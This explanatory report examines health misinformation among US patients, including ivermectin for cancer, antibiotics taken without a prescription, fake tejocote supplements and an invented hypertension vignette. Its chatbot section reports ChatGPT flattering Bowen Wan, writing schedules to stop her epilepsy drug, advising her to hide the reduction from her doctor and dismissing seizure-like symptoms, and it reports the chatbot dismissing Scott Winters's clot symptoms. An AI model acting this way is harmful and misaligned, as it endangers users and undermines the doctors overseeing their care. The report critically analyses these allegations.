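Demand for ivermectin returned in 2025, this time as a cancer treatment. On 9 January the actor Mel Gibson told the podcast host Joe Rogan that three friends with advanced cancer had recovered after taking ivermectin and fenbendazole, a dewormer for animals. Both drugs have affected cancer cells in laboratories, but no clinical trial has shown that either works against cancer in patients. John Mafi, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Michigan Public (2026) that most drugs that look promising in test tubes and mice fail in people.

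In *Ivermectin-Benzimidazole Prescribing Following Celebrity Endorsement*, Rockwell, Kahn and colleagues used the records of 68 million US patients to count prescriptions for ivermectin together with a benzimidazole, the family of dewormers that includes fenbendazole. From January to July 2025, the rate was about twice that of the same months in 2024 (rate ratio 1.97, 99.5% confidence interval 1.70 to 2.29). Among patients with cancer, it was 2.63 times as high as a year earlier. UCLA Health's headline, *Ivermectin prescriptions more than doubled after a celebrity endorsed it*, is misleading because the study did not count prescriptions for ivermectin alone.

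The combination remained rare, at fewer than about seven prescriptions per 100,000 patients a month. Prescription counts also understate use, since people can buy veterinary products and several states now let pharmacies sell ivermectin without a prescription.

The podcast is a likely cause of the rise, but the evidence is weaker than for the Australian television programme about statins, because Rockwell and colleagues only compared one year with the next and did not track a similar drug that the podcast left out. The pattern does fit the podcast's audience. The rate rose 2.6-fold among White patients and 3.1-fold in the South, but barely changed among Asian patients. The small increase among Black patients could be due to chance. The researchers did not report results for Hispanic patients or immigrants, so the study is poor evidence that the claim affected those communities in particular.

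Many more patients ask about ivermectin than receive it. Jonathan Mizrahi, a cancer doctor in New Orleans, told Michigan Public that nearly half of his new patients had brought it up. Asking may do no harm if the patient then accepts chemotherapy, but some patients never start treatment. *Ivermectin and gynecologic cancer* reports that each of its authors has lost patients who chose ivermectin over the recommended treatment.

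Nobody has counted such patients, but research on other alternative treatments gives an idea of the risk. In a study published in 2018, Skyler Johnson and colleagues compared 281 US patients who used only alternative medicine for a cancer that had not spread to distant organs with 560 similar patients who had standard treatment. The alternative medicine group had 2.5 times the risk of death. They also tended to have higher incomes and more education, so poor schooling does not explain their choice.

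Taking ivermectin alongside standard treatment can also cause problems. *Drug-Induced Liver Injury Following Co-ingestion of Veterinary Fenbendazole and Ivermectin* reports liver damage in a man who took both drugs for prostate cancer. Liver damage could force a doctor to delay or reduce chemotherapy. The body breaks down ivermectin mainly with CYP3A4, the enzyme that St John's wort increases. A prescribed drug that blocks CYP3A4 could therefore raise ivermectin to a toxic level.

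### Antibiotics without a prescription

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Someone who takes leftover amoxicillin for a cold gains nothing, because viruses cause colds, but may carry more resistant bacteria afterwards. If she later develops a bladder infection, the drug her doctor would normally prescribe may fail. Some antibiotics also strengthen the effect of the blood thinner warfarin, so a patient on warfarin who treats a toothache with leftover antibiotics could start bleeding without her doctor knowing why.

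The best evidence on Hispanic patients comes from a survey in the waiting rooms of six public clinics and two private emergency departments in Houston between January 2020 and June 2021. *Acculturation and Subjective Norms Impact Non-Prescription Antibiotic Use among Hispanic Patients* (Laytner, Olmeda and colleagues, 2023) reports that 123 of 263 Hispanic patients (47%) had at some time taken antibiotics without a prescription. *A screening question to assess risk of using antibiotics without a prescription*, which draws on the same survey, gives figures of 43% for Black patients and 42% for White patients. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The patients were volunteers, so the survey cannot give a rate for Houston as a whole.

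*Beyond the Prescription Pad* (Olmeda, Braund and colleagues, 2024) found that half of those who had taken antibiotics this way had used leftovers, and 31% had got them from friends or relatives. Only 13% had bought them abroad and 3% in a local shop or market. The most common reasons for taking them were a sore throat, dental symptoms and a cold or flu. In 63% of cases, a doctor had previously prescribed the same antibiotic for the same complaint, so many patients were repeating a doctor's earlier advice rather than following a claim they had seen online.

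Cost and language affected what Hispanic patients said they would do if they felt ill. Those who had trouble paying for doctor's visits had about three times the odds of being willing to buy antibiotics without a prescription in the United States or take them from friends and relatives. Those who faced a language barrier at the clinic had about three times the odds of being willing to use leftover antibiotics, though the margin of error was wide (1.03 to 9.26). *Perspectives on nonprescription antibiotic use among Hispanic patients in the Houston metroplex* (Laytner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports from interviews that even some insured patients turned to people they knew because of what they had to pay for a visit.

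Patients born outside the United States had 8.5 times the odds of being willing to use antibiotics from at least one source without a prescription, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 28. The paper gives inconsistent totals for willingness, 54% in the text and 95 of 262 patients (36%) in a table, so its findings about future use deserve less weight than its finding that 47% had already used antibiotics this way.

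The higher odds among immigrants could reflect habits from countries where pharmacies sell antibiotics over the counter. Mexico began enforcing its prescription rule only in 2010, and many immigrants grew up before then. But such habits can change. Ochoa Mora, Maldonado and colleagues (2025) surveyed 301 people for *Over-the-counter medication use among Mexican immigrants in Southern Arizona* and found that 21.9% had used antibiotics without a prescription before migrating, compared with 7.6% since.

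Stricter US pharmacies may explain much of that fall, and some people may have forgotten what they took decades earlier or not wanted to admit recent use. The 7.6% is also not comparable with Houston's 47%, because the Arizona interviewers asked people to name products from memory, while the Houston interviewers showed people a list of antibiotics with pictures.

The documented causes are therefore custom, cost and leftover tablets. The Houston researchers asked Hispanic patients only one thing about media, which language they preferred, and the answers did not predict willingness to use antibiotics. Whether social media posts encourage the practice remains untested.

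### Traditional remedies and the products that borrow their names

Many traditional remedies are no cause for concern. Ochoa Mora and colleagues counted honey, herbal tea and menthol rubs as one category, and 6% of the Arizona participants had used a remedy in it since migrating. Drinking chamomile tea while taking a prescribed drug is rarely a problem, and a patient whose doctor dismisses it may not mention a more dangerous remedy.

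However, customary remedies are not always safe. Some Mexican families treat children's stomach trouble with azarcón or greta, brightly coloured powders that can be mostly lead. Relatives have passed these remedies down for generations, so the documented cause of the poisoning is custom rather than social media.

Sellers can also use a familiar plant's name for something else. Poison Control's *Tejocote root* explains that tejocote, or Mexican hawthorn, is a small fruit that Mexicans cook in Christmas punch, and that its root is a traditional cough remedy. Companies now sell the root for weight loss, without evidence that it works. CSPI's *These supplements contain toxic yellow oleander* reports that influencers have often promoted one brand, Alipotec, on social media.

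Berland, Kababick and colleagues found in *Online Weight Loss Supplements Labeled as Tejocote (Crataegus mexicana) Root* that sellers had substituted yellow oleander for tejocote. Yellow oleander is a poisonous plant that can stop the heart. Its toxins act like digoxin, a drug for heart failure and irregular heartbeat, so a patient already taking digoxin would in effect be taking a second dose. A doctor who trusted the supplement's label would have no reason to suspect this.

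## What happened when patients managed their treatment with a chatbot?

In the best-documented case, Bowen Wan, a Chinese software engineer in Seattle, stopped taking her epilepsy medicine under a plan she had worked out with ChatGPT, and died in February 2026. Her chat history shows how the advice developed, but no court has decided whether it contributed to her death. In other cases, one man developed blood clots in his lungs after ChatGPT advised him to rest in a recliner, and another poisoned himself with bromide. Nobody knows how common such injuries are, because no health authority counts them.

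### Wan's first changes to her medicines

The New York Times obtained Wan's complete chat history, more than 270,000 messages over three years, and published its findings on 27 October 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI the same day. *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes the newspaper's findings in detail.

Wan developed epilepsy at 14. A drug that had controlled it stopped working, and at times she had several seizures a day. She went on sick leave from Amazon in 2021, and her doctors discussed brain surgery. A newer drug, lamotrigine, eventually reduced her seizures to a few a month.

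She began using ChatGPT in 2023 to ask about relationships, health insurance and disability benefits. By 2025 she was sending it an average of more than 1,500 messages a week. She came to treat it as a friend and called her parents less often.

The first medicines she discussed with ChatGPT were antidepressants. She worried that they were affecting her thinking, so she had it compare drugs and doses and help her write requests to her doctor, Nicholas Poolos, an epilepsy specialist at UW Medicine. Poolos agreed to a change but thought the dose she proposed was too low to work. When she showed ChatGPT his reply, it suggested that she let him prescribe what he thought was right and then decide for herself how low a dose to start with.

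Wan asked whether she could split the tablets without telling the doctor. ChatGPT answered yes and added that some doctors tacitly accept this. Health professionals the newspaper interviewed had never heard of such a practice. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient is splitting tablets may conclude that the drug has failed when the patient has taken only part of the dose.

### Her job and the lamotrigine

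In November 2025, on her 31st birthday, Wan learned that Amazon was cutting her job. She was still waiting for the company's lawyers to supply documents for her permanent residence application. To stay in the United States, she needed a new job by mid-February.

She feared that lamotrigine would slow her thinking and speech in technical tests and English-language interviews. Her worry had a factual basis, since epilepsy drugs can impair thinking, although lamotrigine tends to do so less than many others. Frequent seizures can also impair thinking, and a doctor could have looked for the cause of any impairment.

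In January 2026 Wan asked ChatGPT about partly reducing her medicine. It called the idea reasonable and, as she kept asking, wrote new schedules that ended at zero and predicted how her speech would improve. At first it advised her to consult a doctor, but over several hours it replaced that advice with praise for managing her own medicine. When she said that she distrusted doctors, it told her that their advice often came from a wish to avoid risk.

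According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the parents' complaint alleges that ChatGPT advised Wan before a medical appointment on 29 January not to mention the reduction. It also alleges that she then declined a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine, and that ChatGPT praised her for declining. The test was probably a doctor's last good chance to discover what she was doing.

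### Reassurance about warning signs

Wan soon described symptoms that resembled her earlier seizures. She had trouble understanding what she read. Once, after sitting on the sofa with her computer, she found herself in bed with no memory of the time between. ChatGPT attributed the reading problem to her brain learning to regulate itself without the drug, and called the memory gap a "low-power mode" before sleep.

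In early February she fell silent for at least two minutes during a phone call with her father. The next day she described the call to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked whether it was all right. ChatGPT told her not to worry too much about her health, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026), a second article on the Phoenix site. In another chat she said she was a little scared, and it answered that she did not need to worry at all.

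The New York Times counted at least 158 times that she expressed concern about the reduction. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not.

Near the end, Wan asked whether she should take the drug again or slow down. ChatGPT told her to stay off it the next day and to keep going even if she felt unwell. According to *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, a Swedish news report (Colliander, 2026), her last message, late on 11 February, was about pain in her head, and ChatGPT told her it was not dangerous. A friend found her dead in her apartment on 14 February.

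According to the complaint, she died around 12 February, and the King County medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). The complaint also reports that the lamotrigine level in her blood was about a fifth of the bottom of the laboratory's usual range.

### Why stopping an antiseizure drug is dangerous

A nerve cell fires when sodium ions rush in through channels in its surface. Lamotrigine blocks these channels, mainly in cells that are firing rapidly, as in a seizure. As the drug leaves the body, the cells can fire in long bursts again. Seizures may become more frequent, and a seizure that used to cause only a brief lapse of awareness may spread across the whole brain.

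Gradually reducing the dose lowers this risk but does not remove it. In a British trial published in 1991, the Medical Research Council's study group followed 1,013 patients who had been free of seizures for at least two years. Two years later, 78% of those who continued treatment were still free of seizures, compared with 59% of those who had gradually stopped it. Wan was still having seizures every month, so her risk was probably higher than theirs. Poolos told The New York Times that, given her history, he would not even have considered taking her off the drug.

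SUDEP is the sudden death of a person with epilepsy when an autopsy finds no other cause, such as drowning or a head injury. It affects about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year. It often follows a tonic-clonic seizure, in which the whole body stiffens and jerks. Breathing can fail afterwards, and then the heart stops. In a 2020 Swedish study, Olafur Sveinsson and colleagues found that people who had a tonic-clonic seizure in the previous year had 27 times the odds of SUDEP. The odds were even higher for those who also slept alone, perhaps because nobody was there to turn them over or call for help.

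Trials give the best evidence that treatment prevents some of these deaths. In 2011, Philippe Ryvlin and colleagues combined 112 trials in which people with poorly controlled epilepsy received an extra drug or a placebo. SUDEP killed 6.9 per 1,000 patients a year on placebo and 0.9 on an effective dose of the extra drug. Only about 20 patients died this way, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

A patient who has stopped lamotrigine cannot always safely go back to the old dose. The drug can cause a severe, sometimes fatal rash in which the skin blisters and peels away. Serious rash occurs in 0.08% to 0.3% of adults taking the drug, according to US prescribing information. Starting at a high dose or increasing it quickly appears to raise the risk, so new patients start at a low dose and build up over weeks.

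If a patient stops taking lamotrigine for long enough that the body clears almost all of it, the prescribing information tells doctors to restart the slow build-up as if the patient were new to the drug. For many adults, clearing the drug takes less than a week, but other medicines can shorten or lengthen that time considerably. Lamotrigine gives little protection during the build-up, so a doctor may need to add a faster-acting drug.

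When Wan asked about going back on her tablets, she needed urgent medical help. Staying off them put her at risk of seizures, and resuming her full dose without advice might also have been dangerous. The safest choice depended on how long she had been off the drug and what else she was taking.

### Did the advice cause her death?

There is considerable evidence that stopping the drug contributed to Wan's death. She had symptoms like her old seizures soon after she began the reduction, she had little lamotrigine in her blood when she died, and the trials link weaker treatment to more SUDEP. But people who take every tablet also die of SUDEP, Wan had frequent seizures before January, and nobody saw her die. Drug levels can also change after death, so the blood result is better evidence that she had largely stopped the medicine than of what killed her.

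ChatGPT may have influenced Wan's decision to reduce the drug. In the logs, she first asked about a smaller change and later asked whether to reverse course. She was evidently still open to persuasion, and she might have gone to a hospital if ChatGPT had answered differently. OpenAI could argue that she raised the idea of a reduction herself and would have reduced the drug without a chatbot, perhaps more abruptly, but her questions weaken that argument.

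No court has ruled on any of this. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an earlier version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, a day after the estimated date of death. Pusateri said newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, asking for missing background and giving clear next steps.

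Those improvements may be real, but a test would have to simulate weeks of messages from someone who wants a particular answer and reports worsening symptoms to confirm them for a patient like Wan.

### Chinese, schooling and the visa deadline

The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT may have been less likely to refuse to give medical advice because Wan wrote in Chinese, her first language, and that OpenAI did not warn users about weaker safeguards in that language. The allegation is plausible because so much safety training is in English, but earlier tests found the largest gaps in low-resource languages, which do not include Chinese. To check the claim, researchers would need to run the same long conversations with GPT-4o in Chinese and English and compare how often it refused.

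Wan had an engineering degree from Arizona State University, compared drugs in detail and wrote her own questions to a specialist, so her death is not evidence that low health literacy makes chatbots more dangerous. Her skill may even have made it easier to work around her doctors, because she could write a well-argued request and understand the reply.

Being an immigrant probably mattered in a different way, because she had to find a new job by a fixed deadline to keep her right to live in the country, and her interviews were in her second language. A citizen who lost the same job could have taken longer to look for another and might have had less reason to risk a sudden change in treatment.

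### Scott Winters and the recliner

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, alleges that he stayed home because of GPT-4o until blood clots nearly killed him. His complaint, *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, published by his lawyers at Tech Justice Law, includes excerpts from his chats, but the lawyers chose them, and OpenAI may dispute the context.

Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms. He began using ChatGPT in June 2024, mostly for everyday questions. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek care and told him to consult a health professional. According to the complaint, such disclaimers became rarer as his conversations grew longer, and by February 2025 ChatGPT was interpreting his prostate test without telling him to consult a professional and was offering him a treatment plan.

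ChatGPT later diagnosed Winters with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure. For his dizzy spells, it advised him to rest in a recliner and avoid much movement, and it suggested that his condition would become serious only after eight to ten more episodes. His relatives urged him to see a doctor.

On 13 July 2025 Winters suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries in the lungs. Walking makes the leg muscles squeeze blood up through the veins. When a person sits still for long periods, the blood moves slowly and can clot, and a piece of the clot can break off and travel to the lungs. Hours before the embolism, Winters had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, which can be a sign of a clot in a deep vein. Its response said the pain was not dangerous and appealed to his faith in God.

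According to the complaint, his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause. That is medically reasonable, but dizziness alone might have kept him in a chair. His case would be stronger if the full logs showed that he moved less after the advice than before it.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

Audrey Eichenberger and other doctors described the third case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness. During his first day in hospital he became more paranoid, had hallucinations and tried to leave.

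One patient had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. The body absorbs bromide in the same way as chloride because the two are similar, but bromide leaves the body slowly, builds up and disrupts brain function. Doctors once saw bromide poisoning often because many sedatives contained bromide.

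Because of this resemblance, the laboratory machine also counted bromide as chloride and reported a very high chloride level, which did not fit the other results. A specific test then found bromide at 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3. The man recovered after three weeks in hospital, where he received fluids and an antipsychotic drug.

The doctors never saw his chats. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide is a sensible answer to some questions about chemistry or cleaning, so the man may have framed his question badly and received a correct answer to it.

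| | Bowen Wan | Scott Winters | Bromide patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Engineering degree | Two master's degrees | Had studied nutrition at college |
| Harm | Death from SUDEP | Clots in both lungs | Poisoning with hallucinations |
| Record of the chats | Complete history, read by reporters | Excerpts chosen by his lawyers | None |
| Medical cause | Stopping the drug probably contributed | Immobility likely, according to his doctors | Bromide, confirmed by a blood test |
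| Chatbot's role | Well documented, but disputed | Alleged | Based on the patient's account |

The bromide report has the firmest medical diagnosis but the weakest evidence about the chatbot. In Wan's case the reverse is true.

### How common is this?

One of the few figures comes from the Canadian Medical Association's 2026 survey on health and the media. People who had followed health advice from AI were about five times as likely to report ill effects as those who had not, but the survey cannot establish that AI caused the difference.

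People who are already ill have more reason to ask a chatbot for advice, and more symptoms to report afterwards. Suppose that AI advice harms nobody, and that half of people with a chronic illness report some ill effect, compared with a tenth of healthy people. If 80% of those who follow the advice are chronically ill, but only 20% of the others are, then 42% of the first group will report an ill effect, compared with 18% of the second. The first group would be more than twice as likely to report one, even though AI caused none of them. The groups would have to differ even more in illness to explain a fivefold gap, so AI advice could have caused some of it.

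The survey also relied on people's own judgement of what had harmed them. Someone may blame a chatbot for a headache that would have come anyway, and someone whose cancer it dismissed may not yet know they were harmed. The ratio also doesn't measure severity, since "ill effects" can range from a day of needless worry to a hospital stay.

Lawsuits are an even poorer guide to the rate of harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over a fatal overdose, alleging that ChatGPT had recommended a dangerous mixture of substances. There could be a few such cases whether harm is rare or common. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. If one in a million of them were seriously injured each year, that would be about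 230 injuries, most of which would probably never reach a court or a newspaper.

Some researchers and lawyers argue that the true number is unknown because no system records it. This is largely true in the United States. Doctors and patients can report suspected drug side effects to the FDA, and medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries, but a general-purpose chatbot is usually neither a drug nor a regulated device. Hospitals have no standard diagnostic code for harm from chatbot advice, so a death like Wan's would appear in the statistics as a death from epilepsy.

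Whether anyone discovers these cases also depends on luck. Wan's parents learned what had happened because they looked through her phone, and the bromide patient told his doctors about ChatGPT himself. If a patient deletes the conversation or is too embarrassed to mention it, the medical record won't show that a chatbot was involved. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they are more likely to include dramatic cases than a diabetic whose blood sugar slowly worsens.

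The lack of records does not prove that many injuries go uncounted. Cases in which a chatbot helped someone, such as by persuading them to call an ambulance, also go unrecorded. A useful system would have to record the people harmed and the people helped, along with the number who asked a chatbot for advice.

### Who is responsible?

Wan's parents are suing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and related companies in San Francisco County Superior Court. They make eight claims, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death. They want damages and a court order changing how ChatGPT handles medical advice.

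One claim is that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence, which Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* links to the schedule for reducing the lamotrigine. Winters makes a similar accusation, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The lawyers rely on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a law meant to protect people can itself count as evidence of carelessness. If a court accepts this argument, the families would not have to show from scratch what a careful chatbot company should do.

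Colliander notes that in a separate case about legal advice, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot practise law. It could make the same argument about medicine. The families might reply that the company is a legal person and sold a service that diagnosed illness and planned treatment. Poolos said it would have been malpractice for him to withdraw a drug that was clearly working. It would be odd if advice to withdraw it carried less responsibility because it came from software, but the licensing laws date from a time when only people could give such advice.

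Product liability avoids that difficulty by treating ChatGPT as a badly designed product that came without adequate warnings. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat ideas and words as products, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of another chatbot, Character.AI, to go forward. That ruling does not bind the California court, and the companies later settled. Even if the families win on this point, they must prove that the advice was a substantial cause of the harm, and a jury could reduce the damages if it found the patient partly at fault.

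Winters also relies on a right to "mental autonomy" based on privacy law, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's analysis, *AI in Health Care*. This is the least tested of the theories. His case and Wan's are part of a coordinated group of ChatGPT lawsuits in San Francisco, so an early ruling in one could influence the others. OpenAI has continued to expand in health despite the litigation. It launched Health in ChatGPT in July 2026, a day after a lawsuit tried to block it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block it* (2026).

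The Wan family also criticises OpenAI's rules for its models, arguing that they make the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a fixed limit but the restriction on medical advice only a default that a user can override in conversation. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have also barred tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. But those policies mainly govern what customers may do, and they did not prevent GPT-4o from writing Wan's schedules three months later.

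There is a good argument against banning chatbots from giving any medical advice. A chatbot that refused every personal question could not explain a blood test or tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and the person might turn to a worse source. A narrower limit would avoid most of these problems. The chatbot could explain why stopping an antiseizure drug is dangerous and help the patient prepare for an appointment, but refuse to write a schedule for stopping the drug, however often the patient asked. Some people who cannot reach a doctor would then stop without guidance. That is a real disadvantage, but they would not be much safer with a chatbot that gave them a schedule and explained away new seizures.

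Nelson's family invokes a California law that bars AI systems from implying that they hold a medical licence. The law took effect in January 2026, after Nelson's death and Winters's embolism. It covers only false credentials, so a chatbot that never poses as a doctor could probably still give dangerous advice without breaking it. Utah's AI bill was only a draft in November 2026. Because legislatures rarely apply new duties to past conduct, the San Francisco court will probably have to decide these cases under laws written before people could ask a chatbot for a treatment plan.

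## What does misinformation change for the clinician who prescribes?

Misinformation can lead a doctor to treat the wrong problem. If a patient watches a video and stops taking her tablets without telling her doctor, the doctor may conclude that they don't work and prescribe more. About half of US doctors say misinformation often leads patients to abandon treatment, but a doctor can't reliably tell how often it is the cause. Asking better questions, professional interpreters, teach-back, motivational interviewing and pharmacist follow-up have all shown some benefit, though researchers have rarely tested them on patients who believed a false claim.

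### What doctors report

The Physicians Foundation, a US non-profit, has surveyed doctors about misinformation twice. The first survey, in May 2025, had 1,002 respondents, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical misinformation on the rise*. The second was answered online by 1,002 US doctors between 4 and 18 March 2026, according to Medical Economics' *The trust gap between physicians and federal health agencies has doubled* (2026). The foundation presents the second survey's results in *The Effect of Misinformation and Disinformation on Physicians’ Ability*. Some of the figures below come from TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) and Fierce Healthcare's *Docs are seeing more patients influenced by mis- and disinformation*.

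| Doctors who said that | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation influenced their patients at least a moderate amount | 61% | 69% |
| It influenced their patients a great deal | 24% | 31% |
| It had a moderate or major effect on their ability to provide good care | 57% | 65% |
| They were confident or very confident of having the tools to talk to sceptical patients | 37% | 26% |

In 2026, 49% of doctors said misinformation often led patients not to take medicines or follow treatment, and 45% said it often led patients to refuse recommended care.

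If these were random samples, a rise of eight points would be unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error on the change would be about four points. But doctors who are frustrated by misinformation may be more willing to answer a survey about it. One of the foundation's headline figures, that 74% of doctors are "not confident" they have the tools and support to talk to sceptical patients, includes those who were "somewhat confident". According to Fierce Healthcare, only 13% felt they lacked the tools.

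The 49% is a share of doctors, not patients. Suppose a doctor sees 80 patients a week, and two of them have stopped a medicine because of something they read. She might fairly answer "often". Her answer also depends on what patients tell her. One who cannot afford his tablets may find it less embarrassing to say that he read about side effects, while another who stopped because of a video may say he forgot.

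Doctors have misjudged their patients' trust before. In December 2022 the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, polled 806 doctors and 2,210 other adults. It found that 68% of the doctors thought patients' trust in them had fallen over the previous two years, but only 21% of the other adults said their trust had fallen. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey (2026) found that 87% of adults were confident in their own doctor or other primary care provider in August 2026, almost the same as two years earlier. The foundation's surveys are therefore good evidence that doctors are worried, but weak evidence that misinformation is why their patients miss tablets.

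Doctors blamed social media far more than chatbots. About 48% named it as the biggest source of patients' misinformation, followed by influencers (17%) and word of mouth (12%). Only 3% named chatbots, although KFF's May poll found that almost as many adults used chatbots for health each month as used social media. Gary Price, the foundation's president, said he does not know why chatbots ranked so low, according to Medical Economics. Chatbots may give better answers than a typical post, or patients may not mention using them. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, nearly half of 1,692 doctors said they would never want patients to use AI to interpret X-ray, scan or pathology results. Patients who expect that reaction have a reason not to tell their doctor they used a chatbot.

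### One patient and four visits

Lan is an invented patient, a 61-year-old school cook who speaks Vietnamese and little English. In January her doctor prescribes lisinopril for high blood pressure. Three weeks later she has a dry cough and watches a video in Vietnamese claiming that blood pressure tablets destroy the kidneys. She stops taking the lisinopril and tells nobody, not even the adult son who interprets at her appointments.

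| Visit | Blood pressure | What the doctor does | What happens at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 162/94 | Prescribes 10 mg of lisinopril a day | Lan takes it for three weeks, then stops |
| March | 164/92 | Raises the dose to 20 mg | She collects the tablets but takes none |
| June | 161/95 | Raises the dose to 40 mg and adds a second drug, amlodipine | She takes neither and buys potassium tablets online |
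| September | 163/93 | Considers a third drug | |

At each visit the doctor asks whether Lan is taking her tablets, and her son says yes, so the clinic's medication list includes two drugs she does not take and leaves out the potassium. Such lists are often wrong even without misinformation. Suen and colleagues describe a study of 219 uninsured patients in Pittsburgh, in which 72% of White patients and 79% of Black patients had at least one medication discrepancy.

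Malcolm Law, Nicholas Wald and colleagues combined 354 trials and reported in 2003 that a single blood pressure drug at its standard dose lowers the upper reading by about nine points on average. Lan's reading has not changed, so the drug seems to be failing. The unchanged reading is a clue but not proof, because people respond differently and a reading can change by nine points from one day to the next. Ordinary painkillers can also raise blood pressure, and so can a joint supplement that contains a hidden steroid.

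Missed tablets are a common explanation. In Leicester, England, Maciej Tomaszewski and colleagues tested the urine of 208 patients with high blood pressure and reported in 2014 that a quarter had missed some or all of their prescribed drugs. The test could not show why. Pharmacy records would not have helped in Lan's case, because she collects her tablets every month.

Doctors often raise doses or add drugs without establishing whether the patient takes what she has already been prescribed. Michele Heisler and colleagues examined the records of 38,327 US veterans and reported in 2008 that doctors increased treatment after about 30% of high blood pressure readings. They did so almost as often for patients who had been missing their medicines as for those who had not.

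The tablets cannot harm Lan while they stay in a drawer. But if she goes to hospital with pneumonia, a nurse may give her every drug on her list. Her body is not used to 40 mg of lisinopril together with amlodipine, so her blood pressure could fall sharply. If she is also dehydrated, lisinopril could injure her kidneys, and she would have good reason to think the video was right.

**Requests for unsuitable drugs.** In June, Lan asks for potassium tablets because another video says potassium lowers blood pressure. Potassium in food can lower it, but lisinopril makes the body retain potassium, and too much can disturb the heart's rhythm. The doctor refuses, and Lan buys the tablets herself. They would become more dangerous if she started taking lisinopril again.

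Other doctors might have agreed, because patients' requests can change what they prescribe. In a trial published in 2005, Richard Kravitz and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to 152 doctors. Some described mild distress after a setback, for which an antidepressant is usually unnecessary. Doctors prescribed an antidepressant in 10% of these visits when the actor did not ask for medication, 39% when the actor asked for medication in general, and 55% when the actor named a brand seen on television. The requests came from advertising, which is not necessarily false, but a request prompted by a false post could have a similar effect.

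A doctor normally checks kidney function and potassium soon after a patient starts lisinopril. Lan refuses the blood test because she heard in the video that clinics use the results to sell more drugs. A normal result might have reassured her about her kidneys. Refusing a test can also hide that a patient has stopped taking a medicine, as Bowen Wan's parents allege happened before her death.

**Follow-up.** After the September reading, the doctor may write "resistant hypertension" in Lan's record and look for rare causes, such as a hormone-producing tumour. A doctor who sees her next year may trust that label and not ask about the tablets again. In the 2026 survey, 43% of doctors said misinformation often contributed to unnecessary tests and procedures. Some of those tests may result from incomplete histories like Lan's, but the survey did not examine why doctors ordered them.

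### Asking about remedies, posts and chatbots

Lan's doctor could change his approach in September by asking for a professional interpreter and seeing her without her son. He could say, "Many people miss tablets. How many did you take in the past week?" instead of "Are you taking your tablets?" When she says none, he could ask what made her stop and what she has heard about the medicine.

Her answer would reveal two separate problems. The cough is probably a real side effect of lisinopril. It affects perhaps one user in ten, and studies of Chinese patients have found higher rates. The doctor could replace lisinopril with losartan, which acts on the same hormone system but rarely causes a cough. He could also explain that high blood pressure damages the kidneys over time, that these drugs occasionally harm them too, and that the blood test is meant to catch this harm early.

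He should not restart everything on the list. A safer plan would be one drug at a normal starting dose and no potassium tablets, with a blood test and another reading within a few weeks.

Patients often withhold the kind of information Lan did. Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues surveyed 4,510 US adults in two groups and reported in 2018 that 81% of one group and 61% of the other had withheld relevant information from a clinician. Many said they did not want to be judged or lectured. In 2019 Hope Foley and colleagues combined earlier surveys and found that only about a third of people who used herbal and similar remedies told their doctors. Common reasons for not telling them were that the doctor had not asked or might disapprove.

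A small change in how doctors ask about other concerns can help. In a trial of 20 family doctors and 224 patients, published in 2007, John Heritage and colleagues had some doctors ask, "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?" Others asked whether there was "anything else". The "something" version reduced patients' unmet concerns by 78% compared with usual care, while the "anything" version had no clear effect. Neither made visits longer. The difference may be lost in translation, because Vietnamese and Spanish do not mark it the same way as English.

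A doctor could ask directly about remedies: "Do you take any teas, vitamins, joint tablets or medicines from family or from abroad?" He could also ask whether the patient has discussed the medicine with ChatGPT or a similar program, and offer to read the answer with her. Nobody appears to have tested in a trial whether this question uncovers missed tablets.

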